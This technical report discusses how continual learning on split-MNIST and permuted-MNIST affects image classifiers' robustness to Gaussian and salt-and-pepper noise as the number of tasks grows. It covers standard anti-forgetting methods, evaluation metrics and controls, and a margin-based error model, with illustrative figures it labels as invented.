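# Robustness of continually trained networks to noisy inputs as the number of tasks grows

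## Continual learning, the two MNIST benchmarks and noisy inputs

Continual learning means training one neural network on a sequence of tasks without full access to the data from earlier tasks. Suppose a network learns to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, then 2s from 3s, and so on through five pairs of digits. After the fifth pair, it still labels clean 0s and 1s correctly, but it starts to mislabel the same images when they have a little added grain, like the grain a camera produces in poor light. Right after learning the first pair, it labelled equally grainy images correctly. Testing the network only on clean images would not reveal this change.

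Most continual learning research concerns forgetting, a more basic failure in which the network gets clean images wrong too. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, also list noise tolerance among the things a continual learner needs besides avoiding forgetting. They mainly mean networks that must train on uncleaned data, or on data whose noise level shifts over time. Few studies have added noise only at test time and measured its effect as the number of tasks grows.

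### Why sequential training causes forgetting

A network's answers depend on numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these in small steps to reduce a loss, which measures error on the training examples. When training moves on to a second task, the loss counts only that task's examples, so the steps can move the parameters away from values that worked for the first task.

In 1986 Hinton and colleagues guessed that training a network on new data would do little harm to old tasks, because the effects of the many small updates would mostly cancel out. But as van de Ven and colleagues recount, McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found that even a small amount of training on new data caused drastic forgetting, far worse than in people, which is why the literature calls it "catastrophic". The same network can learn both the old and new tasks if training mixes their examples, so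 the forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity. Researchers therefore use joint training, in which the network sees all tasks at once, as a rough ceiling for performance, and sequential training with no protective method as the floor.

### Building the two benchmarks

Both benchmarks start from MNIST, which contains greyscale images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. It has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image measures 28×28 pixels, so the network receives 784 brightness values per image.

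Split-MNIST divides the ten digits among five tasks. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) used consecutive pairs (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, up to 8 and 9) in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, which later work usually cites for the benchmark. Each pair supplies about 12,000 training images and 2,000 test images, and the network never trains on a pair again after moving to the next. Their small network was close to 100% accurate on the second pair just after learning it. By the end of the sequence, its accuracy on the first two pairs had fallen to chance (50%) unless they added a method to protect against forgetting. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, instead assigned the digits to pairs at random, so the order differed between runs.

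Every Permuted-MNIST task includes all ten digits, but each task applies its own random reordering of the 784 pixel positions to every training and test image. The images look like static to a person, but a network can still learn to recognize the digits because the reordering is the same for every image in the task. *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (2018) describes the usual version, in which the first task is ordinary MNIST and nine shuffled versions follow.

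Permuted tasks go back at least to *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013), which used a pair of differently shuffled tasks to imitate problems that share a structure but differ in format, such as learning Italian after Spanish. The norm later became ten tasks, and *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting with hard attention to the task* (2018) notes that papers typically report average accuracy after ten permutations. Roughly 10<sup>1930</sup> permutations are possible, so the sequence can be made much longer. *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022) used up to 100 tasks, and *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) used up to 800.

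Small differences between versions of permuted MNIST can matter when noise is added. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) padded the images with a blank border to 32×32 pixels and then shuffled all 1,024 positions. Noise added after the padding also falls on the 240 border pixels, which carry no information about the digit. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) shuffled only a central square of the image in some runs and varied the square's size to control how similar the tasks were.

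Permuted-MNIST has an advantage over split-MNIST for studying the effect of the number of tasks. Split-MNIST runs out of digits after five tasks, and some of its digit pairs look more alike than others. Permuted-MNIST's shuffled tasks are all equally hard for a fully connected network, because every pixel feeds every unit of the first layer and the order of the pixels makes no difference. If the tenth task makes the first one more fragile, the tenth task's difficulty is therefore not the reason. Van de Ven and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers no longer used permuted-MNIST often because they considered it too artificial, and *Stochastic Engrams for Efficient Continual Learning* (2025) calls it an unreliable indicator of continual learning ability. Those criticisms may be fair when the aim is to rank methods for practical use.

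This equality does not hold for convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns such as the bar of a 7. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) counted the training images that a network never got wrong again during training after first learning them. There were 55,012 on ordinary MNIST and 45,181 on a shuffled version.

### Three test settings

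A network trained on a given sequence of tasks can score very differently depending on what information comes with the test image and what answer the test requires. Van de Ven and Tolias separated three such settings, all of which can be tested with split-MNIST.

- **Task-incremental:** the image comes with the information that it belongs to the second pair. The network only has to choose between 2 and 3, and it usually has a separate set of output units for each pair.
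- **Domain-incremental:** the image comes without its task. The network has two output units, which all five tasks share, and must say whether the image shows the first or the second digit of a pair. With consecutive pairs this amounts to "even or odd". It does not have to work out which pair the image came from.
- **Class-incremental:** the image again comes without its task, and the network must choose among all the digits it has seen so far, which means all ten at the end.

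In 2022, van de Ven and colleagues trained a network on five tasks with no protection against forgetting. Its average accuracy was 84.3% in the task-incremental setting, 60.1% in the domain-incremental setting and 19.9% in the class-incremental setting. A network that classified only the final pair of digits correctly would also score about 20%. Joint training gave 98% or more in all three settings.

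The setting also changes what counts as an error under noise. Suppose noise on an image of a 0 raises the network's score for "8" above its score for "0", while the score for "1" stays low. This is an error in the class-incremental setting. In the task-incremental setting, if the task is to tell 0 from 1, only those two scores are compared, so the answer is still correct.

Permuted-MNIST fits most naturally into the domain-incremental setting, where the network must classify the digit without being given the permutation that produced the image. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) points out that in the class-incremental form the network must also identify the permutation, so ten tasks give 10×10 classes.

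### The standard methods

Four methods, all of them several years old, turn up again and again as comparisons in later experiments.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) comes from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It estimates how much each parameter matters to the old task and then ties that parameter to its old value with a spring, stiffer for the parameters that matter more. While the network learns task B after task A, training minimises

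$$\text{loss on task B} \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2,$$

where $w_i$ is the current value of parameter $i$, $a_i$ is the value it had after task A, $\lambda$ sets the overall strength, and $F_i$ (an entry of the Fisher information matrix) measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to a small change in that parameter.

Synaptic intelligence (SI), which Zenke and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the same kind of penalty as EWC but measures each parameter's importance differently. It adds up how much the parameter's movements contributed to the fall in the loss, then divides by the square of the distance the parameter moved. SI computes this sum during training, whereas EWC needs a separate calculation at the end of each task.

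Learning without forgetting (LwF) constrains the network's outputs but not its parameters. Li and Hoiem's (2016) version, in *Learning without Forgetting*, first records the old network's outputs for the new task's images. It then trains the network on the new labels while keeping its old-task outputs close to the recorded ones, so the method needs no images from old tasks.

Replay mixes examples from earlier tasks into the training data for the current one. These examples may be stored images or the output of a second network trained to generate them. The technique dates from the 1990s, and *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) applied it to reinforcement learning. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019) found that training on current examples plus a very small store of old ones beat more elaborate methods on benchmarks including permuted-MNIST.

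How well these methods protect clean accuracy depends heavily on the test setting, as the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues shows for split-MNIST (average clean accuracy over the five tasks, in percent):

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| SI | 99.2 | 66.9 | 21.2 |
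| LwF | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 |
| Replay (100 stored images per digit) | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

EWC looks almost perfect in the first column and nearly useless in the last. Van de Ven and Tolias got good first-column results from EWC only with penalty strengths several orders of magnitude above the usual ones. They suggest this is because two-digit tasks are so easy that the importance estimates are tiny.

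The methods rank differently on permuted-MNIST. In the domain-incremental setting, van de Ven and Tolias measured 94.3% accuracy for EWC and 95.3% for SI, against 78.5% with no protection. LwF reached only 72.6%, less than with no protection, presumably because one task's shuffled images look nothing like another's and so are poor substitutes for them. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the EWC experiments in a paper with the same title as the original. They confirmed that EWC reduces forgetting but did not fully match the original accuracy. They also found that forgetting on permuted-MNIST was fairly mild, and that over ten tasks EWC was clearly ahead only on the first. Mild forgetting is useful for research on noise, because noise can't lower accuracy on an old task much further if clean accuracy has already collapsed.

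In their standard form, EWC and SI estimate each weight's importance from clean training data, and LwF and replay train the network to match target outputs on clean images. None of the four methods therefore directly protects the network's tolerance of noise on old tasks.

### Kinds of input disturbance

Gaussian noise is the grain of the opening example. It adds an independent random number to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and then clips the result to the permitted range:

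$$\tilde{x}_i = \text{clip}(x_i + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

*ConwayNet* (2026), a study of noise resistance in image classifiers, uses values of $\sigma$ from 0.08 to 1.20, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Salt-and-pepper noise (also called impulse noise) turns a chosen fraction of pixels fully black or fully white with equal probability. *ConwayNet* varies that fraction from 3%, about 24 pixels of an MNIST digit, to 90%. In later sections, the noise drop is the difference between clean accuracy and accuracy under such noise.

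Both kinds of noise are corruptions, which are changes to an image that don't depend on the network classifying it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, assembled fifteen corruptions for photographs, including blur, snow, fog and compression artefacts, each at five strengths. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, did the same for digits with fifteen corruptions, though Gaussian noise is not one of them. Their simple convolutional network, trained on clean MNIST, had an accuracy of 99.2% on clean digits, 95.2% under salt-and-pepper noise and 98.3% under shot noise, which is random variation in the amount of light that reaches a sensor. The strengths of the two kinds of noise are not directly comparable, but shot noise grows with brightness and so leaves MNIST's black background black, which probably helps. Accuracy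 fell much further, to 56.3%, when the digit was shifted within the frame.

In Permuted-MNIST, the order of blurring and shuffling matters because blur averages neighbouring pixels. Blur softens the strokes of the digit if applied before the shuffle, but mixes pixels from unrelated parts of the image if applied afterwards. Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise treat every pixel independently, so they have the same effect in either order.

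An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make a particular network fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of corruptions, while adversarial robustness is accuracy under the most harmful change within a small size limit. A researcher can test a network on the same noisy images after its first task and after its fifth, but must normally recompute adversarial perturbations each time because the network has changed.

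Resistance to adversarial perturbations does not guarantee resistance to corruptions such as noise. Mu and Gilmer found that a network trained against adversarial perturbations had 57.5% accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise, compared with 95.2% for the ordinary network. Earlier work had found that this kind of network resists small changes by, in effect, rounding each pixel to black or white. Rounding removes slight changes in shade but does not correct a black pixel that has turned white. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) argues that corruptions are a more relevant threat than adversarial perturbations in many practical applications.

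Some experiments add noise to the training images and give each task its own noise, which the network has a chance to learn. Many papers also use "noise" to mean wrong training labels, but that is a different problem because the images themselves are unchanged.

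## How to measure noise robustness after each task

To measure forgetting, researchers usually test the network on every task after each stage of training and record the scores in a grid. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, write $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. A study of noise needs a third index, for the strength of the noise:

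$$A(t,k,s) = \text{accuracy on task } k \text{ at noise level } s \text{, after training through task } t.$$

Level $s=0$ means clean test images, so $A(5,1,0)$ is the clean accuracy on the first task once the network has learned the fifth. For Gaussian noise, $s$ is the standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise drop compares clean and noisy accuracy for the same network and task:

$$D(t,k,s) = A(t,k,0) - A(t,k,s).$$

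Forgetting of task $k$ is $A(k,k,0) - A(t,k,0)$, the clean accuracy just after learning the task minus the clean accuracy now. (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato average the same difference over tasks, with the sign reversed, and call it backward transfer.) The fall in noisy accuracy then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{A(k,k,s) - A(t,k,s)}_{\text{loss of noisy accuracy}} = \underbrace{A(k,k,0)-A(t,k,0)}_{\text{forgetting}} + \underbrace{D(t,k,s) - D(k,k,s)}_{\text{added noise drop}}.$$

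The added noise drop is how much more accuracy the network loses to noise now than it did just after learning the task. If it is zero, the network may have become worse at the task, but noise lowers its accuracy by no more than before.

### A worked example

Suppose a network learns split-MNIST in the task-incremental setting, and its scores on the first pair of digits, 0 and 1, change as follows (the numbers are invented):

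| | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Noise drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| After task 5 | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Change | −9 | −25 | +16 |

The network lost 25 points of noisy accuracy, 9 from forgetting and 16 from a larger noise drop. Testing only clean images would reveal just the 9 points, while testing only noisy images might lead researchers to attribute all 25 to noise.

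These figures make the noise look milder than it is, because a network that guesses between two digits is right half the time. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, give a correction for this. They designed it for multiple-choice tests of language models, but the arithmetic is the same for digits. It assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the $c$ options. If the model knows a fraction $q$ of the answers, its accuracy is $a = q + (1-q)/c$, and so

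$$q = \frac{ca - 1}{c - 1},$$

which for two digits is simply $2a-1$. The four scores become 98, 90, 80 and 40. Every gap doubles, so forgetting still accounts for 36% of the total loss, but the noise now looks far more destructive. After task 1 it wiped out 8 of the 98 points that the network knew, or 8%. After task 5 it wiped out 40 of 80, which is half. Without the correction, the same two proportions are 4% and 22%.

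Noise may bias a network towards one answer instead of making it guess evenly, so that it labels almost every grainy image "1". Its accuracy on an equal mix of 0s and 1s would still be near 50%, but nearly all the errors would be on the 0s, so accuracy is worth reporting separately for each digit.

A second check takes the images that the network classifies correctly when clean and counts how many it misclassifies when noisy. The noise drop can understate these errors, because noise occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one and the two kinds of change cancel out in an average. For the same reason, Harmon and colleagues count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right.

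In the example, the network correctly classifies 1,800 of 2,000 test images after task 5 when they are clean and 1,400 when they are noisy. If noise corrected none of the 200 clean errors, it made 400 of the 1,800 correct answers wrong, or 22%. If it corrected all 200, it made 600 wrong, or 33%. Finding the exact figure requires the results for each image. The same calculation after task 1 gives between 4% and 5%, so forgetting alone does not explain the network's greater fragility in this example.

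The 1,800 clean images that the network classifies correctly after task 5 are probably easier than average, which still biases the comparison in favor of the later network. Restricting the comparison to images whose clean versions the network classified correctly at both stages removes this bias. In the example, at least 1,780 images would qualify.

Margins provide information that accuracy doesn't, because a network can still classify an image correctly after the correct class has lost most of its lead over the next-best class. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) tracked 20 classes of photographs as a network began its second task. Accuracy on them fell almost to zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while a margin-type measure declined gradually over many epochs. Recording margins several times during each task, as well as at its end, would show whether they shrink before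 accuracy on noisy inputs falls.

### Comparison with relative corruption error

The noise drop is close to a measure that Hendrycks and Dietterich devised for comparing classifiers of photographs. Their corruption error adds up a network's error rates at five strengths of one corruption, then divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as the baseline. A network can do well on this simply by being accurate on clean photographs. Their *relative* corruption error therefore subtracts the clean error first:

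$$\text{Relative CE} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}.$$

Error is one minus accuracy, so each term in the numerator is a noise drop. The subtraction makes a large difference. The average corruption error of ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, was 76.7% of AlexNet's, but its average relative corruption error was 105.0%. ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes on corrupted photographs because it made fewer mistakes in general, and corruption lowered its accuracy slightly more than it lowered AlexNet's.

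Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline will do, but in continual learning the natural one is the same network just after it learned the task. With this baseline, the relative measure at a single noise level is $D(t,k,s)/D(k,k,s)$, which is 20/4, or 500%, in the worked example. The plain corruption error is 30/5, or 600%. The two measures differ much more when the network has lost accuracy on clean inputs without becoming more sensitive to noise. If it had scored 90% on clean inputs and 86% on noisy ones after task 5, its plain corruption error would have risen to 280%, while the relative measure would have stayed at 100%.

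The ratio is unstable when the baseline drop is small, as it often is on MNIST with mild noise. If the initial drop had been 2 points instead of 4, the same final drop of 20 points would have given a ratio of 1,000% instead of 500%. A difference in percentage points is therefore safer for one kind of noise on MNIST, while the ratio is more useful for averaging over several corruptions that differ in difficulty.

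Both measures make a network look more robust than it is when its clean accuracy is already low. If it has completely forgotten how to tell 0 from 1, it scores 50% with or without noise, so its noise drop is zero. This can happen on split-MNIST, where a network trained without protection against forgetting can be at chance on the first pairs by the end of the sequence. The noise drop is of little use unless clean accuracy on the same task is well above chance.

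### Running the test

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network on the clean images of each task in turn, and save a copy of it after every task.
2. Add noise to the test images of each task at several fixed levels, and store the results.
3. Test every saved copy on all the tasks it has learned so far, at every level including zero, without any further training.
4. Repeat the whole sequence with different random seeds.

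*Noise levels.* Noise levels can be borrowed from work on photographs, but they may not suit digits. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* chose its training noise from nine standard deviations inspired by the noise in Hendrycks and Dietterich's photograph benchmark. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) added Gaussian noise to MNIST digits and to the small colour photographs of CIFAR, and found that accuracy fell much faster, and to lower minimums, on MNIST. A trial with a network that has learned only one task can show which levels are useful. If the weakest level changes nothing and the next already reduces the network to guessing, the levels leave no room to see a change in robustness. Mu and Gilmer kept only corruptions that leave the digit readable to a person, which is a sensible upper limit. For permuted tasks, readability has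 to be judged before the pixels are shuffled.

Studies of several corruptions can follow *RECAP* (2026), which adapts all fifteen of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions to MNIST at five strengths, making 75 corrupted test sets. This collection is called MNIST-C, like Mu and Gilmer's benchmark, but unlike that benchmark it includes Gaussian noise.

Researchers can also measure robustness without fixed noise levels. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* describes a search that draws one random noise pattern for an image and increases its strength until the network makes an error. The robustness score is the median strength at which this happens over the test set. An image that the network gets wrong without noise has a strength of zero, so forgetting also lowers this score unless the researcher removes such images first.

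Clipping noisy pixels to the permitted range makes the noise smaller than intended (*Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, 2020). The effect is large on MNIST, where most pixels are fully black. Half of the random numbers added to a black pixel are negative, and clipping sets the pixel back to zero in those cases. This reduces the average squared noise on that pixel from $\sigma^2$ to about $\sigma^2/2$. It also brightens the background by about $0.4\sigma$ on average, or 0.15 at $\sigma = 0.38$. Results from two studies that use the same $\sigma$ are therefore not comparable if only one clips.

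The effect of the noise also depends on whether it is added before or after the images are rescaled. Many programs rescale MNIST before training by subtracting the mean brightness (0.13) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.31). Noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ added after rescaling is equivalent to noise with $\sigma$ of about 0.09 on the original scale.

Each image should receive several independent noise patterns, perhaps ten, and every saved copy of the network should be tested on the same ones. Otherwise, part of the measured difference between task 1 and task 5 will come from chance differences in the noise. Repeated draws do not remove the uncertainty from having a limited number of test images. With 2,000 images, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points at 95% accuracy and 1 point at 70%.

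Testing one network on ten noise patterns also doesn't show how much networks differ between training runs. The seeds should therefore change the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and the permutations or the pairing of digits. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* averaged its results over 30 runs.

### Why Gaussian noise treats all permutations alike

For a fully connected network, permuted-MNIST tasks remain equally hard under independent Gaussian noise. Let $P$ be a reordering of the pixels, so that the network sees $Px$ in place of the image $x$. Each pixel's noise comes from the same bell curve, independently of the others, so shuffling a noise pattern $\varepsilon$ gives a pattern $P\varepsilon$ that was just as likely in the first place. Clipping also acts on each pixel alone. It follows that

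$$\text{clip}(Px + \varepsilon) \quad\text{and}\quad P\,\text{clip}(x + \varepsilon)$$

have the same distribution, so the order of noise and shuffle does not matter.

The network's first layer multiplies the image $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. If a permutation $P$ shuffles the pixels, shuffling the columns of $W$ to match leaves the layer's output unchanged, because $(WP^{-1})(Px) = Wx$. A fresh network starts with independent random weights, so every arrangement of its columns is equally likely. Fresh networks trained on different permutations therefore have the same noise drop on average.

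Blurring the digits after shuffling them breaks this equality. The neighbours of a white pixel are often white in an ordinary digit but mostly black in a shuffled one, so the same blur dims the pixel much more. If the first task is ordinary MNIST, the blur would affect every later task more than the first, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of the number of tasks. Blurring the digits before shuffling them avoids the problem.

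On permuted-MNIST, a few fresh networks trained on any single permutation can serve as the control for the whole sequence. Split-MNIST needs a fresh network for every pair of digits, because some pairs, such as 3 and 5, are much more similar in shape than others, such as 0 and 1.

### Confounds and controls

Differences in difficulty between digit pairs measurably affect continual learning. In *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Nguyen, Achille and colleagues (2019) drew 120 random sequences of five pairs from the 45 possible pairs of MNIST digits. They estimated each pair's difficulty from the internal responses of a separate, already trained network, and ran each setting with ten seeds. Sequences with higher total difficulty tended to end with higher error. For synaptic intelligence (SI), the correlation was modest on MNIST, from 0.22 to 0.36 depending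 on network size, but reached 0.86 on CIFAR photographs. They measured error only on clean inputs, but a pair that is hard to separate when clean probably leaves smaller margins for noise to overcome.

A single-task network, trained from scratch on task $k$ alone, controls for the task's difficulty. If the noise drop on "4 or 5" is 12 points for the sequential network and 11 for the single-task network, most of the sequential network's drop is due to the difficulty of those digits.

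Comparison with single-task networks also shows whether the sequential network is less robust to noise on later tasks as soon as it has learned them. *Knowing when we do not know* (2021) makes a similar comparison for clean accuracy, subtracting the sequential network's score on a task it has just learned from the score of a network trained only on that task. The equivalent for noise is $D(k,k,s)$ minus the single-task noise drop.

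The single-task network should be the same size as the sequential one. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato split one network's hidden units among 20 independent networks, which is fair under a fixed budget but would distort a comparison of noise drops. Size alone can change robustness, at least on photographs, where Hendrycks and Dietterich found that enlarging ResNeXt-50 to ResNeXt-101 lowered its average relative corruption error from 88.6% to 80.1%.

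The class-incremental setting adds another confound because the number of possible answers grows with every task. Michel, Chierchia and colleagues (2023), in *New metrics for analyzing continual learners*, illustrate this with a classifier that guesses at random and so has nothing to forget. On five tasks of two classes each, its accuracy falls from 50% after the first task to 10% after the fifth, which the standard formula counts as 40 points of forgetting on task 1. They correct for this by rescaling a network's scores by those of the random classifier.

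Noise makes this worse, because a noisy image of a 0 can be mistaken for nine other digits after task 5 but only one after task 1. The correction for guessing has to use the current number of classes. In the worked example, this correction raised the added noise drop from 16 points to 32. If the same four scores came from a class-incremental network, with two classes after task 1 and ten after task 5, the corrected figure would be 14.

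Joint training on all the classes seen so far is the better control because it shows how much noise lowers the accuracy of a network that classifies the same ten digits but didn't learn them in sequence. It also helps separate forgetting from confusion between similar classes. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) points out that a fall in accuracy can mix the two, and a jointly trained network also has to distinguish the similar classes. A check that takes less compute is to compare only the class-incremental network's scores for 0 and 1, ignoring the other eight. If the accuracy drop from noise on task 1 then shrinks to its original size, the network can still distinguish a noisy 0 from a noisy 1, and the errors come from confusion with digits it learned later.

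Joint training also separates the effect of learning tasks one after another from the effect of fitting several tasks into one network. Suppose that in the worked example the noise drop on the first pair is 7 points for a jointly trained network and 4 for a single-task network. Then 3 of the 16 points of added noise drop would come from having five tasks in one network, and the other 13 from learning them one after another. The joint network should train for as many steps as the whole sequence, so that the amount of training does not distort the comparison.

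Some experiments change the noise and the number of tasks together. *The Effect of Architecture During Continual Learning* (2026) trains a network on five curve-fitting tasks, with noise introduced into each subsequent task, and a graph benchmark covered later in the report raises the noise from task to task. These designs can compare methods on the same sequence, but they cannot show whether a poor score on the fifth task comes from its noise or its position. Comparing the results with a joint or single-task network does not fully solve this, since each would be given the same noisy data. Instead, every task should be tested at every noise level after every stage, as $A(t,k,s)$ requires. If the training images must be noisy, the order of the noise levels should vary between runs.

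### What permuted-MNIST can and cannot test

Farquhar and Gal argue in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* that permuted-MNIST is an unrealistic best case, because new situations in practice tend to look confusingly like old ones. A Mars rover, for example, may mistake new terrain for terrain it knows. Permuting pixels is like randomly rewiring the rover's sensors, which does not happen in practice. A network trained on ordinary digits makes uncertain predictions on shuffled digits because they are unlike anything in its training data, but it tends to make confident wrong predictions on unfamiliar digits that are not shuffled.

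They tested this by training a network on one task and then starting a second. In the split version, the first task was the digits 0 to 4 and the second was 5 to 9. In the permuted version, the second task was a shuffled copy of the first. They measured the average entropy of the predictions early in the second task, where zero means complete confidence. It was 0.003 in the split version and 0.453 in the permuted one.

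This matters because the training signal at each output is the predicted probability minus the correct value, so confident errors produce large changes to the weights. Those changes can overwhelm a penalty that protects old knowledge, such as the one in elastic weight consolidation (EWC). On permuted-MNIST, the changes start out small and the penalty has more influence. Final-layer gradients measured over 100 runs were consistent with this explanation. But the explanation is incomplete, because making the penalty up to 1,000 times stronger did not significantly improve results on split-MNIST.

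If later tasks disturb the network less on permuted-MNIST than they would elsewhere, the benchmark probably also understates the added drop in accuracy from noise. This is an inference from results on clean images, since Farquhar and Gal did not test noisy ones.

They recommend class-incremental split-MNIST as a basic test and criticise the task-incremental version, because a network given the task identity never has to distinguish a 1 from a 7. In the class-incremental setting, however, EWC and a related method retained accuracy only on the most recent task, which leaves no clean accuracy on old tasks for noise to reduce. The test is therefore informative about noise only with a method, such as replay, that preserves accuracy on the old digits. Even then, it has only five tasks, and the number of classes rises with each one.

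Permuted-MNIST remains useful for isolating the effect of the number of tasks. Every task has ten classes and the same difficulty, and shuffling all the pixels removes features that tasks might share. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) used it to study unrelated tasks for this reason. The benchmark also suits studies of very long sequences. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* used 800 tasks to measure loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in the ability to learn new tasks. Accuracy on each new task rose at first and then fell steadily. *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) extended the sequence to 7,000 tasks and again found a steady decline in an ordinary fully connected network. *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning* (2026) still uses the benchmark to study plasticity.

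Those studies measured clean accuracy on the current task, but a study of noise would also test earlier tasks. The single-task control is essential in sequences this long, because a network that has lost plasticity may learn its 800th task poorly and show a large drop in accuracy under noise before any later task can interfere.

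## Theory of why later tasks can weaken noise robustness

Noise makes a network misclassify an image when it changes the scores by more than the margin, which is the difference between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. Later tasks can make an old task more fragile by shrinking its margins or by making them more sensitive to pixel changes. In both cases, the network can still classify clean images correctly. For small noise, one formula covers both effects. Most published theory of continual learning deals only with forgetting, but several of its results concern margins, and the formula gives an idea of what they would mean for noisy images.

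### The error formula

Let $m$ be the margin on a clean image $x$, and let $g$ be the length of the input gradient, which measures how steeply the margin changes as the pixels change. Under Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with a small standard deviation $s$, the margin changes almost in a straight line:

$$m(x+\varepsilon) \approx m + \nabla m(x)\cdot\varepsilon.$$

The last term multiplies each pixel's noise by that pixel's component of the gradient and adds up the results. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is itself Gaussian, here with mean 0 and standard deviation $gs$. The network makes an error when the sum falls below $-m$, so

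$$P(\text{error}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{gs}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

Suppose that a network has just learned a task, and that one image has a margin of 4 and an input gradient of length 8. Noise with $s = 0.2$ typically changes the margin by $8 \times 0.2 = 1.6$. An error requires a change 2.5 times as large, which happens 0.6% of the time. Now suppose that later tasks reduce the margin to 2.4 and raise the gradient to 10. The typical change is then 2, an error requires only 1.2 times as much, and the error rate is 11.5%. The clean answer is still right because 2.4 is above zero, although noisy errors have become 18 times as common. (All these values are invented.)

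Robustness to noise depends only on the ratio of margin to gradient. If further training doubles every score, the margin and the gradient both double and the error rate stays the same. A shrinking margin therefore suggests fragility but doesn't prove it, so researchers who record margins after each task should also record gradients.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, derived a version of this formula for any number of classes and tested it on networks trained on a single task. The formula is exact for linear classifiers. For other networks, they compared it with the error rate over 10,000 noisy copies of each image. It was most accurate for weak noise, and it stayed accurate over a wider range of noise in more robust networks, probably because they are closer to linear. For 50 colour photographs, the formula took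 two seconds on a graphics processor and testing the noisy copies took 20 minutes, so it would be practical to apply the formula to every saved copy of a continually trained network.

With more than two classes, the simple formula counts only errors in favour of the closest rival class. By the end of class-incremental split-MNIST, an image can have nine equally close rivals, which could produce up to nine times as many errors (5.6% instead of 0.6%) even if the original margin stays the same. The real increase would be smaller, because noise that lowers the score for "0" narrows its lead over all nine rivals at once, so the higher figure would often count the same noisy image several times. The full formula corrects for this double counting.

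Clipping noisy MNIST images brightens their black background, which shifts the margin in a consistent direction that depends on how the network responds to the extra brightness. If later tasks change that response, clipped noise can do more damage even if $m$ and $g$ stay the same.

### An illustration with many tasks

A simple model can extend the formula to a long sequence. Suppose again that an old image starts with a margin of 4 and a gradient of length 8. Each later task changes the margin by an independent random amount with mean 0 and variance 0.64, so a typical change is 0.8 up or down. It also adds an independent random vector to the gradient, with an average squared length of 16. Random vectors in 784 dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so their squared lengths simply add up. After $n$ later tasks, the margin has variance $0.64n$ and $g^2$ is about $64 + 16n$.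 Averaged over many such images, the error rates are

$$\text{clean error} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-4}{\sqrt{0.64n}}\right), \qquad \text{noisy error} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-4}{\sqrt{0.64n + s^2(64+16n)}}\right).$$

With $s = 0.2$, this gives the following results (in percent, each rounded separately):

| Tasks learned | Clean error | Noisy error | Noise drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
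| 5 | 0.6 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 14.3 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 12.6 | 22.0 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 23.8 | 31.0 | 7.3 |

Noisy accuracy falls before clean accuracy. After five tasks, the network still classifies more than 99% of the clean images correctly, but its noisy error has risen twelvefold. Later, forgetting lowers clean accuracy too, so the noise drop shrinks even though the network is not becoming more robust. A study that measured the noise drop only at the end of a 50-task sequence would miss its peak.

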